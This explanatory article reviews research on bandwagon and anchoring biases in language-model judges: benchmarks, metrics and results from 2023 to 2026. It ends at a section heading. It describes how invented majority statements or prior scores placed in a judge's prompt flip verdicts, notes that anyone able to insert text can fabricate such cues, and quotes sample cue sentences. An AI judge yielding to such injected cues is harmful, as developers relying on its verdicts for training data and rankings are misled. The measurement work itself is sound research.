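# Bandwagon and Anchoring Effects in Language-Model Judges That See Other Verdicts

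## How a judge comes to see other verdicts, and how its response is measured

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades text, usually text that another language model wrote. A developer gives it a prompt containing a question, one or more answers, and grading instructions, and its reply is the verdict: a score, a label, or a choice between two answers. Human raters lean towards opinions they have already heard, and in the past few years researchers have tested whether model judges do the same. Most of that work concerns two effects known from psychology. The bandwagon effect is a shift of the verdict towards the answer that, according to the prompt, most people prefer. Anchoring is a shift towards a number or label that the judge saw beforehand, even one that carries no information. Both effects matter because developers act on these verdicts and often pass them on to another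 judge.

### The judge and its prompt

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called the method "LLM-as-a-judge". They wanted a cheap substitute for human ratings of chatbots, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. They described three formats, which developers can combine. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, it also sees a reference solution. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single-answer scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes.

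Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in the survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, write any such evaluation as one function:

$$(\mathcal{Y}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{F}) = E(\mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{R})$$

A judge takes as input the type of evaluation $\mathcal{T}$, the criteria $\mathcal{C}$, the item $\mathcal{X}$ and optional reference material $\mathcal{R}$. It returns a result, an explanation and feedback for improving the item. None of the inputs is meant for another judge's verdict, so the judge receives any such verdict as extra text, with no separate channel for it.

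*Justice or Prejudice* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CALM, a framework for measuring twelve biases of judges. Its pairwise prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge of two AI assistants and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, while ignoring the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The model writes a short comparison, then gives the letter A or B in a fixed format. A variant in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) has nearly the same wording but asks for a whole number from 1 to 9 for each answer, so the verdict gives a margin as well as a winner.

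*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical scoring prompt. The judge receives a task, one answer and a rubric, and returns a score from 0 to 5 with a short rationale. Scores from 3 up to 4 mean "good", scores from 4 up to 5 mean "very good", and an answer needs at least 4.0 to pass.

Even an ordinary scoring prompt can contain a number that the judge could anchor on. Ye and colleagues' prompt for a 1–10 scale includes a statement that the reference answer can receive an 8. The 8 did not come from an earlier judge, and none of their twelve tests varies it.

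Developers use a judge's choice between two answers as a preference label for training, so a flipped verdict trains the new model towards the worse answer. In a revision loop, a program has an answer rewritten until its score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 4, a drop from 4.1 to 3.9 triggers another round, while a drop from 3.4 to 3.2 changes nothing. Zheng and colleagues used judges to compare chat models, which is also how an automated leaderboard works. Random errors tend to average out in a ranking, but a consistent bias towards the system with the better reputation does not.

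### How another verdict gets into the prompt

A cue is any sign of someone else's verdict in the prompt. A judgment is blind if the judge sees no cue and informed if it sees one. Cues can reach a judge in at least five ways.

- A prior score stays in the prompt as metadata. Kapetanovic and colleagues reproduced this with a short block that gave the attempt number, a note that the answer was a revision, and the earlier score. Since a revision loop returns only the answers that failed, every prior score on this route lies below the threshold, and the cue always points down.
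- An upstream label travels with the item. In a second experiment the same researchers used data from a system that sorts messaging campaigns into compliant, drifting and prohibited. They asked a judge to re-check items that carried a wrong label.
- Fellow judges in a debate read one another's verdicts and reasons over several rounds. Li and colleagues describe systems in which models collaborate or compete in this way, and regard the question of how the models should settle their differences as open. The cue comes with arguments here, which makes it hard to tell deference from being persuaded by a good point.
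- A meta-judge reads several judges' verdicts and picks one or writes its own. The earlier judges may all have worked blind, in which case only the last verdict is an informed one.
- A majority statement tells the judge what most people prefer. Ye and colleagues added a sentence of the form "70% of people believe that Assistant B's answer is better in this question", with percentages from 60 to 90.

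That last sentence was not based on a poll. Majority statements like it appear mainly in experiments, though a tally of panel votes pasted into a later judge's prompt would look much the same.

### The human originals

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, tested how strong the urge toward social conformity is. Six to eight confederates gave the same wrong answer aloud to an easy question about which of three lines matched a reference line, and the one real subject answered next to last. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, give the subjects' error rate as 36.8% among 123 subjects, against an average of 25% in 44 strict replications. Their replication in Bern found 33%, and 25% when they paid for correct answers. Accounts of Asch's experiment usually leave out how many people resisted. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology's picture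 of human nature, puts the independent answers at roughly 68%.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes anchoring as one of three rules of thumb that people use for uncertain estimates. Kapetanovic and colleagues recount a demonstration in which a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65, and participants then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. Those who saw 10 answered 25%, and those who saw 65 answered 45%. The proposed explanation is that people start from the number they see and adjust too little.

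The two demonstrations differ in how much reason subjects had to trust the cue. Asch's confederates seemed to have examined the same lines as the subject, which was some reason to take them seriously. A spin of a wheel has no bearing on the membership of the United Nations. Most cues in the experiments on judges fall between the two. Kapetanovic and colleagues, for instance, drew their prior scores at random, like the wheel, but presented them to the judge as a real earlier evaluation.

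### Counting changed verdicts

For pairwise judging, Ye and colleagues run the judge three times on each pair. The first run gives a blind verdict $y$. The second repeats the unchanged prompt and gives $y_{\text{rand}}$. The third adds the cue and gives $\hat{y}$. Over a data set of $N$ pairs they then compute two shares:

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } \hat{y} = y}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{CR} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } y_{\text{rand}} = y}{N}$$

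The robustness rate (RR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the cue is added. The consistency rate (CR) is the share that stay the same when the judge is asked again without the cue. CR is below 1 because these models sample their output with some randomness (Ye and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0.7). The difference CR − RR is the rate of excess flips, the verdict changes that chance alone does not explain.

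An invented example shows the limits of these numbers. Two judges gave identical verdicts on 100 pairs of answers in both blind runs. The majority statement then names the answer they had preferred in 50 pairs and the one they had rejected in the other 50.

| Run | Flips to the named answer | Flips away from it | Verdicts unchanged | Final verdicts for the named answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind repetition, either judge | 5 | 5 | 90 | 50 |
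| With the statement, first judge | 20 | 2 | 78 | 68 |
| With the statement, second judge | 11 | 11 | 78 | 50 |

The robustness rate of 0.78 means that 22 verdicts changed when the statement was added, but ten of those would probably have changed anyway, so the excess is 12. The reason to measure the consistency rate is to avoid attributing all 22 changes to the statement, and this correction matters more when the judge is less stable.

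Both judges have the same robustness rate and the same excess flips, but only the first followed the crowd. The second became less steady and flipped as often against the majority as with it, which any irrelevant sentence in the prompt might cause. Ye and colleagues test that possibility as a separate bias by telling the judge that one of the assistants loves eating pasta. A flip rate alone therefore cannot show conformity, which has to be measured by counting the verdicts for the answer the cue named, before and after the cue is added. In Asch's design, errors showed the direction because the majority was wrong and yielding to it meant answering incorrectly.

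Excess flips can be negative even for a judge that follows the crowd. If the statement always names the answer the judge already preferred, the cue can make its verdicts more consistent. Flips might drop from 10 to 4, for example, which gives an RR of 0.96 against a CR of 0.90. The table shows a smaller effect of this kind. The first judge's 12 excess flips consist of 15 more flips towards the named answer and 3 fewer away from it, a net movement of 18 verdicts.

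Ye and colleagues tested the bandwagon effect on 150 pairs, so a robustness rate of 0.78 is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. They report a single consistency rate for the full data set of 439 pairs from which the 150 came, so the two rates are only roughly comparable when one is subtracted from the other.

The researchers' printed example of the effect also needs care. GPT-4-Turbo compares two descriptions of the taste of fresh bread and chooses A. After the researchers add that 70% of people prefer B, it chooses B and cites "general consensus" in its explanation. But its first explanation credits A with mentioning butter and aroma, which appear in the answer printed under B, and says B opens with a disclaimer, which appears in A. It seems to have preferred the same text both times. Either the labels were swapped somewhere between the experiment and the page, or the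 judge mixed them up. Because these experiments record each verdict as a letter, a labeling error can look like a change of preference.

Scores are easier in one respect, because a shift has a sign. The basic measure is the mean informed score minus the mean blind score for the same answers, $\Delta = \mu_{\text{informed}} - \mu_{\text{blind}}$. A negative $\Delta$ counts as a pull towards the prior score only if the prior score is below the blind one.

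A second measure is the slope, which is how far the verdict moves for each point the anchor moves. In the wheel demonstration, the anchors were 55 points apart and the estimates were 20 points apart, so the slope was about 0.36. A judge can show a large shift with a slope close to zero. This would happen if it marked an answer down on reading that an earlier judge had failed it, by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1 or 3.

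### Influence, shared error and evidence

Two judges can agree without influencing each other, because they may make the same mistakes. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), so they must have made the same mistake on at least 19 answers, though neither had seen the other's verdicts. These models date from 2023, and GPT-4 made the mistake only twice, but the same reasoning applies to newer judges. Measuring influence requires comparing a judge's verdicts on the same answers with and without access to other verdicts.

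A judge can also be right to move its verdict toward the others it sees. *Making better decisions in groups* distinguishes people whose knowledge overlaps through circumstance from people who actively adapt to each other, either because they want to fit in or because they believe that others know better. Only the wish to fit in is plainly a fault in a judge. If an earlier judge is competent and looked at the same answer, its score is evidence worth using, though how much weight it deserves is a theoretical question.

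An experiment can therefore measure a large shift in a judge's verdicts without showing that the judge made an error. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their prior scores at random, regardless of answer quality, but did not tell the judge, so a low score labelled as a prior evaluation looked like a real one. They acknowledge this and limit their claim to whether judgments stay independent. They also mention a finding that anchors can help human raters' calibration when individual ratings are noisy. A single robustness rate does not measure how well a judge uses cues, which depends on whether it shifts more for a reliable cue than for a worthless one and whether its verdicts become more accurate.

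### Two senses of amplification

Writers on this subject use "amplify" for two different comparisons. Amplification along the chain means that a shift or error is larger at the end of a chain of judges, where later judges see the verdicts of earlier ones, than in a single judge given the same cue. For example, a wrong score might change 10 verdicts in 100 when a single judge sees it, and 25 in 100 by the time a fifth judge has read the previous four verdicts. Amplification relative to humans means that the cue shifts model judges' verdicts more than human raters' verdicts. Testing this requires giving people and models the same cue on the same items, but it doesn't require a chain.

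Whether model judges yield more than people do to other verdicts and whether a chain of them drifts from the truth are separate questions. Judges might yield less than people do to any one cue, yet a chain of ten could still end up further from the truth than the first judge was. A chain of judges that yield more than people do might still move back toward the truth, because each new judge also reads the answer being judged and some of them correct the error.

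## Experiments that tell the judge what most people prefer

The most direct test of the bandwagon effect adds a statement of what most people prefer to a judge's prompt and measures how the verdicts change. Two research groups ran this test on a range of judges, one in 2023 and the other in 2024. Both found that an invented percentage swayed most of the judges, but they disagreed on whether the size of the percentage mattered. The models are now old, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest, and gaps in both designs affect how to interpret them.

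### Sixteen judges and an invented 85%

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had 16 language models answer 50 questions and then judge one another's answers. Half of the questions came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and the rest needed several steps of reasoning, such as whether Queen Elizabeth I read Jean-Paul Sartre, who was born three centuries after her death. The first fifteen models gave 105 pairs of answers per question, or 5,250 in total, and the sixteenth joined later. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, together with a reference answer, and had to name the more coherent answer. The prompt allowed only a reply of the form "System Star is better", with no explanation.

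For the bandwagon test, the researchers added one line with a made-up statistic below the answers, such as "85% of people believe that System Star is better." They then counted how often the judge chose the system named in that line.

The table shows this share for every judge, next to the shares for three variations: a random percentage between 50 and 85, a percentage of 0, and an irrelevant line such as "System Star likes to eat oranges and apples." The last column gives the share of replies to the bandwagon prompts that contained a usable verdict. Dashes mark variations that Koo and colleagues did not run.

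| Judge (billions of parameters) | 85% | 50–85% | 0% | Irrelevant line | Usable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT (7) | 0.95 | – | – | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| ChatGPT (175) | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| InstructGPT (175) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| OLMo (7) | 0.83 | – | – | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Baize (7) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Cohere (54) | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
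| Vicuna (13) | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| WizardLM (7) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Alpaca (13) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| OpenAssistant (12) | 0.72 | – | – | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Mistral (7) | 0.54 | – | – | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Falcon (40) | 0.28 | – | – | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Koala (7) | 0.13 | – | – | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 (70) | 0.04 | – | – | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 (undisclosed) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
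| LLaMA (65) | 0.00 | – | – | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Koo and colleagues put the score of a judge that picks at random at 0.25. Such a judge would pick the named answer half of the time, so 0.25 makes sense only if each pair needs two verdicts, with the judge choosing Star when the line names Star and Square when the line names Square. Koo and colleagues describe this switch for the human version of the experiment but do not spell it out for the models. GPT-4's score of 0.00 suggests that they did the same there. A judge that ignores the line would still pick the named answer in about half of its single verdicts, but it would almost never follow the line both times, so it should score about 0.00 when both verdicts are required. If each verdict were counted separately, 0.00 would mean that GPT-4 rejected the named answer every time.

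If this reading is right, ChatGPT's score of 0.86 means that moving one invented sentence from one answer to the other reversed ChatGPT's choice in 86% of pairs. If the scores came from a plain count instead, chance is 0.5 and Mistral's 0.54 shows almost no effect.

Ten of the 16 judges in the table scored above 0.70 (Koo and colleagues write 11 of 15). Four of the scores deserve little weight, because LLaMA gave a usable verdict in only 3% of its replies, Koala in 23%, and OLMo and Llama 2 in a little over 40%. Of the other 12 judges, which mostly kept to the reply format, nine scored above 0.70. Falcon's low score probably reflects a preference for the first answer rather than resistance to the majority statement. In a separate test of order, it chose whichever answer came first in 74% of pairs, which leaves little for a majority statement to change. GPT-4 is the only judge in the table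 that gave usable, fairly stable verdicts and was unmoved by the majority statement.

The irrelevant line works as a control, and it splits the swayed judges into two groups. Vicuna, Alpaca and OpenAssistant chose a system described as fond of fruit about as often as one that 85% of people supposedly preferred. Any mention of a system below the answers seems to have been enough to sway these three, so "bandwagon effect" is probably the wrong name for their behavior. ChatGPT, Cohere, Mistral and Baize chose the system much more often with the majority statement than with the irrelevant line (0.86 against 0.06 for ChatGPT), so they reacted to the statement's content.

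Koo and colleagues also compared sizes within two model families and concluded, on thin evidence, that larger versions were less affected. Llama 2 scored 0.42 with 7 billion parameters, 0.28 with 13 billion and 0.04 with 70 billion, but the largest version often failed to give a verdict. Vicuna's scores were 0.50, 0.81 and 0.69 from smallest to largest. Human raters who saw the same kind of line followed it less often than most of the models.

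### Six judges on preference data

In 2024, Ye and colleagues tested their majority statements on 150 answer pairs from data sets for preference training, in which each question has a preferred and a rejected answer. The six judges wrote a short comparison before each verdict. Each judge's main robustness rate is the mean over four versions of the statement, with majorities of 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The table lists excess flips per 100 verdicts, and its last column gives the robustness rate for the sentence about an assistant who loves pasta.

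| Judge | Consistency rate | Robustness rate, majority statement | Excess flips per 100 | Robustness rate, pasta sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.925 | 0.791 | 13.4 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.904 | 0.710 | 19.4 | 0.785 |
| GLM-4 | 0.884 | 0.690 | 19.4 | 0.814 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.906 | 0.688 | 21.8 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.856 | 0.638 | 21.8 | 0.729 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.915 | 0.610 | 30.5 | 0.878 |

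All six judges changed more verdicts after a majority statement than on a plain repetition. Ye and colleagues judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet the most resilient overall, and it had the best rates when they swapped the order of the answers, added fake citations, attached identity labels or inserted the pasta sentence. But it had the worst rate for the majority statement, so a developer who picked a judge by its average robustness would have picked the one most affected by this cue.

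The sentence about pasta changed as many of GPT-4o's verdicts as the majority statement did, and for ChatGPT the two rates are only 2.5 points apart. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the majority statement changed 27 more verdicts in 100 than the pasta sentence did, and for GLM-4 it changed 12 more. These two models, especially Claude, give the best evidence that judges reacted to the claimed majority and not just to an extra sentence. The majority may still have influenced GPT-4o, but its 13 excess flips don't prove conformity.

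The consistency rate comes from 439 pairs and the bandwagon rates from 150, but this mismatch matters little for the main result. If the 150 are a random draw, their true consistency rate should lie within about five points of the reported one, and the smallest gap in the table is 13 points. The mismatch could change the order of the middle four judges, though, because their excess flips all lie within three points of one another.

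### Which answer the majority statement favoured

The prompt template of Ye and colleagues has a blank for the name of the favoured assistant, and they do not say how they chose the name. In all the examples they print, the majority statement backs the worse answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran most of the CALM tests in October 2026 and followed those examples, so every majority statement backed the worse answer. They also noticed that the original data always show the better answer first. If the 2024 experiment used that order and always backed the worse answer, its majority statement always named Assistant B.

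A statement that always names the worse answer can sway a judge only on pairs where the judge had picked the better one. Suppose a judge gets 75 of 100 pairs right without the statement, which is about what Ye and colleagues report for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step instructions. The judge already agrees with the statement on the other 25 pairs, so 30 excess flips must come mainly from the 75 it got right. The statement therefore reversed about two in five of the judge's correct verdicts, a higher rate than the figure of 30 per 100 suggests.

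The fixed order of the answers also affects the results. A judge that tends to prefer the first answer will look accurate on such data, and the same tendency will make it less likely to follow a statement that most people prefer the second. ChatGPT changed 43% of its verdicts when Ye and colleagues swapped the two answers, so its bandwagon figure reflects both the influence of the majority claim and a strong dependence on position.

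The robustness rate doesn't show which way a verdict moved, and two newer benchmarks address this in different ways. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that the CALM measure cannot separate a biased judgment from one that was wrong to begin with. For each type of bias, they sample 500 pairs with human preference labels. To test for bandwagon bias, they add a statement that 90% of people believe one answer is better, and they measure bias only on pairs that the judge got right without the statement. When the statement backs the worse answer, each counted flip is therefore a change from the correct verdict to the one the claimed majority prefers.

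If an experiment keeps only the pairs that the judge first got right, some of those verdicts were lucky, and a second run will get some wrong even with the same prompt. Counting these errors requires a blind repetition. Lukassen and colleagues include one by sending every original prompt twice. They use all 439 pairs, put the better answer first in only half of them, and compare accuracy before and after the cue. When the cue always names the worse answer, this comparison shows the direction of the change.

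As with prior scores, a shift towards the cue need not be a mistake. Developers usually validate judges against human preferences, so a judge that gave weight to a real poll of what people prefer would become more accurate by that standard. This applies more to Ye and colleagues, whose pairs carry preference labels, than to Koo and colleagues, whose judges had a reference answer to compare against. Where judges lost accuracy in either experiment, it was because the claim about what most people prefer was false.

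There are still two reasons to fault the judges for being swayed by the majority statement. First, the prompts asked for a comparison of the answers themselves, and Ye and colleagues listed the criteria. Second, anyone who can get text into the prompt can invent a percentage. The swayed judges were also able to notice the cue. When Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to look for bias in the judging prompts, it identified the majority statement every time.

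### Whether the percentage matters

Koo and colleagues replaced 85% with 0% for eight judges. The line then meant that nobody prefers System Star, so a judge that reacts to its meaning should no longer choose Star because of it. ChatGPT and Cohere behaved this way, and their scores fell from 0.86 and 0.82 to zero. Vicuna's score barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.79. Koo and colleagues concluded that Vicuna reacted to the phrase about what people believe and not to the number. They suspected the same of Alpaca and InstructGPT, whose scores fell only to 0.52 and 0.56. The results with the fruit line fit this explanation for Vicuna and Alpaca and suggest that even the phrase was unnecessary for them.

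Drawing the percentage at random between 50 and 85 made less difference. ChatGPT fell from 0.86 to 0.70 and Cohere from 0.82 to 0.65, possibly because smaller majorities influenced them less. But Vicuna rose from 0.81 to 0.96, and a smaller majority is unlikely to have a stronger effect. If scores can move by 15 points for reasons unrelated to the percentage, drops of 16 and 17 points are weak evidence that the percentage matters.

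Ye and colleagues varied the percentage in steps and concluded that it had no significant effect. The table below shows their robustness rates at each step, with the average of the six judges in the last row.

| Judge | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.773 | 0.787 | 0.805 | 0.800 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.698 | 0.718 |
| GLM-4 | 0.703 | 0.676 | 0.664 | 0.716 |
| ChatGPT | 0.680 | 0.667 | 0.707 | 0.699 |
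| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.635 | 0.630 | 0.662 | 0.623 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.563 | 0.613 | 0.638 | 0.627 |
| Average | 0.678 | 0.681 | 0.696 | 0.697 |

Average robustness rose slightly as the claimed majority grew, and five of the six judges were a little more robust at 90% than at 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed the most verdicts when the claimed majority was smallest. With about 150 pairs in each cell, most of these differences are within sampling error, so the results are best read as showing no trend in robustness with majority size.

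The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. One changed the percentage from 85% to 0%, which reverses the sentence's recommendation, while the other varied it from 60% to 90%, which changes only the recommendation's strength. Both tested ChatGPT, in different versions, and their results are consistent if it distinguished "most people" from "nobody" but treated all majorities alike. Neither study tested percentages between 0% and 60%. Saying that 30% of people prefer an answer implies that most prefer the other one, so a judge that reacts to the phrase without considering the number would favor the less popular answer. This would be a cleaner test than 0%, since it is odd to say that nobody prefers an answer.

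Whether a judge should treat a 60% majority differently from a 90% majority depends on what it is estimating. If the task is to predict which answer most people prefer, either majority identifies that answer equally well in a large poll. But if the task is to assess quality, a larger majority suggests a wider gap in quality, and a sensible judge would shift its verdict further. The statements give no sample size, and the prompts ask for quality. Flat rates therefore look more like insensitivity to the number than like sound statistical reasoning, but the experiments cannot rule out the latter.

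Some support for the first comes from research on peer pressure, in which a model answers a question and is then shown disagreement. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compares named speakers who assert a wrong answer with the same answer repeated without a speaker. One unattributed line moved the model in 91.6% of cases, and one named speaker did so in 51.3%. With six of each, the rates were 74.7% and 62.7%. The model was answering questions rather than judging answers, and the rates vary with the set-up. Still, a model that yields more to an unattributed line than to a person is probably not weighing how many people agree, and a judge that behaves the same way would be little affected by the percentage of people who prefer an answer.

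### Reruns with 2026 models

Only two of the six judges from the 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were still available when Lukassen and colleagues repeated it in October 2026. They added five models from 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Each judge received 1,756 prompts with a majority statement, one for each of the 439 pairs at each majority size (60, 70, 80 and 90%). Unlike the original experiment, the rerun shuffled the order of the answers, and it used almost three times as many pairs.

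Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer in a single pass and write no text, so they cannot reason in writing before they decide. Most are ordinary language models fine-tuned for this purpose, and one, Perplexity Decider, is built on the same Qwen3.8-27B that served as a judge. The typed decision models were more biased overall than the 2026 language models, and several sided with the answer that most people allegedly preferred. Lukassen and colleagues count a bias only if the judge reacts wrongly to at least 5 prompts in 100 beyond chance, even at the lower end of the confidence interval, so these are not marginal cases.

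The 2026 results matter more in practice than the 2023 results. Typed decision models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language-model judges and are more consistent when given the same prompt twice. That consistency can falsely reassure a developer who never tests the judge with a cue in the prompt. The bandwagon effect also can't be dismissed as a defect that newer models have outgrown, because several of the typed decision models available in October 2026 still show it.

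### Why close pairs move more than clear ones

A simple model of the judge explains why the same majority statement can change many verdicts on one data set and few on another. Let $m$ be the judge's margin in favour of answer A, and let $b$ be the push that the statement gives to answer B. The probability that the judge chooses A, without and with the statement, is then

$$P_{\text{blind}}(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad P_{\text{informed}}(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m-b)}}$$

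A push of $b = 1$ towards B lowers the probability of choosing A from 95% to 88% on a clear pair with $m = 3$. On a close pair with $m = 0.5$, the same push lowers it from 62% to 38%, so the judge now favours B. The push changes the likely verdict only when it is larger than the margin.

The model also predicts that verdicts on close pairs will change more often when the judge is simply asked again, and the consistency rates of Ye and colleagues fit this. Their six judges repeated their verdicts in 97% to almost 100% of cases on factual questions, where the answers differ clearly in quality, and in 86% to 93% on preference data. Ye and colleagues offer the same explanation for their finding that biases were stronger on preference data. That finding is less secure than the explanation, because they tested each type of cue on only one kind of data, and never tried a majority statement on the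 factual questions. An emotional tone, which they tested only on factual questions, produced some of their lowest robustness rates. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) later tested both kinds of data with statements that credit a majority with the wrong answer, and reasoning models had an advantage only on the factual questions.

Typed decision models allow a more direct check because their probabilities show how sure they were before the cue arrived. Lukassen and colleagues found that in most of their tests, the verdicts that flipped were mainly ones the model had been unsure of. They also found that well-calibrated probabilities, which match how often the model is right, did not protect against bias.

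Even a confident verdict can change under pressure. In the peer-pressure experiments of *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, the model initially assigned 90% probability to a correct answer and 6% to the wrong answer. Pressure then raised the wrong answer's probability by 79 percentage points. In terms of the simple model, that push exceeded a wide margin. A single majority statement seems to push judges less, based on the share of verdicts that survived one in 2024. If so, it should mostly affect near-ties, which are common when a judge compares two strong systems for a leaderboard or two drafts from the same model.

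## Whether reasoning models resist the majority statement

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. None of the judges in the 2023 and 2024 experiments were reasoning models, and they wrote a short comparison at most. Later experiments suggest that longer reasoning makes a judge somewhat less likely to follow a false majority statement, but not immune to it. In the cleanest comparison, reasoning reduced the effect of an irrelevant sentence about as much as that of the majority statement, so it may make verdicts more stable in general without making a judge better at ignoring majority opinion specifically.

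### How reasoning could help or mislead a judge

A reasoning model can compare the answers before giving its verdict and, if the question has a checkable solution, work out that solution itself. Once it has found an arithmetic error in an answer, the claim that 90% of people prefer that answer gives it little reason to choose it. A judge that replies with a single letter has no written assessment of its own to weigh against the majority statement.

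Reasoning protects a judge imperfectly because the majority statement is in the prompt from the start. It can affect every step, and later steps build on earlier ones. Preference data often contain no error for the reasoning to find. One answer may be more complete and the other shorter, and a judge can defend either choice by stressing the criterion that favors it. Longer reasoning also gives the judge more room to build a case for the popular answer.

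In the simple model from the previous section, reasoning could reduce flips by widening the margin $m$ or shrinking the push $b$. For the close pair in that section, with $m = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the majority statement lowered the probability of choosing the better answer from 62% to 38%. If reasoning widens the margin to 2, the probability falls from 88% to 73%. If it halves the push instead, the probability falls from 62% to 50%. A wider margin makes the verdict more resistant to any stray sentence in the prompt, while a smaller push reduces only the effect of the majority statement. An experiment needs an irrelevant sentence as a control to distinguish the two.

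### Reasoning models next to their ordinary relatives

Wang, Lou and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (April 2025). They tested DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same family, and a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1 against the original Llama 3.3 70B. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, had no reasoning counterpart.

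The preference data consisted of four sets of 100 answer pairs. The factual data consisted of four sets of 100 exam questions with ten options each, so this task was closer to taking an exam than to judging written answers. The researchers added a false statement that most people preferred a wrong answer. Their printed prompt tells the model to reply with only a letter, so the ordinary models had no room to reason, while the reasoning models could still think before replying.

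The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the data sets. The factual columns leave out history because, for both reasoning models, the published history results are identical to the psychology results, which looks like a copying error.

| Judge | Reasoning model | Preference data, before | Preference data, after | Factual data, before | Factual data, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 73 | 66 | 63 | 61 |
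| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 74 | 37 | 51 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 71 | 39 | 63 | 59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason | yes | 68 | 40 | 49 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 70 | 50 | 83 | 81 |

On preference data, every judge lost accuracy after seeing the majority statement, and only GPT-4o still did better than chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning gave no protection here. The group averages support this, since the ordinary models lost about 25 points and the reasoning models about 24. But the averages are close only because GPT-4o, an ordinary model, lost just 7 points. Within each family the reasoning model lost less than the ordinary one, with drops of 20 points against 32 for DeepSeek and 28 against 37 for Llama.

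The DeepSeek result is more reliable than the Llama result, because R1 lost less accuracy than V3 on all four preference sets. The Llama models ended three points apart, which is within sampling error for 400 pairs. Some of ordinary Llama's figures also cannot be right, because with two options, accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of verdicts that change. Its accuracy on the programming pairs fell by 30 points, but its robustness rate implies that only 23% of its verdicts changed.

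On factual data, the majority statement lowered no judge's average accuracy by more than about four points. Wang and colleagues consider the reasoning models more robust on this data, but this mostly reflects R1's higher accuracy, which was already about 20 points above the next best judge's before the statement was added. R1's accuracy fell by two points and V3's by four. R1's largest drop was in mathematics, from 92% to 82%. The Llama model trained to reason was the least stable of the five judges, keeping only 56% of its verdicts, compared with 86% for R1. Many of its changes were probably unrelated to the statement, since its accuracy on the unaltered mathematics questions was 37% in the majority test and 57% in another of the paper's tests. The experiment did not rerun the judges without the statement to measure how often their verdicts change anyway.

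Even on factual questions, crediting a wrong answer to a renowned expert, such as a Harvard historian, did much more damage than the majority statement. V3 lost 22 points on average over the four factual sets, while its reasoning counterpart R1 lost 11. In the Llama family, the reasoning version lost more than the ordinary one, 20 points compared with 14.

Zhou and colleagues also credit reasoning with making judges more robust. Among the three models they class as strong reasoners, the false majority overturned 9% of correct verdicts for o4-mini, 15% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It overturned 23% for Kimi K2, which answers without extended reasoning, and 44% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These models differ in size, age and developer, so the ranking cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 is within sampling error, and over all twelve biases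 in the benchmark Kimi K2 did as well as o4-mini. The set-up also matters, since R1 lost 15% of its correct verdicts in this benchmark and nearly 30% on the preference data of Wang and colleagues.

### One model with thinking switched on and off

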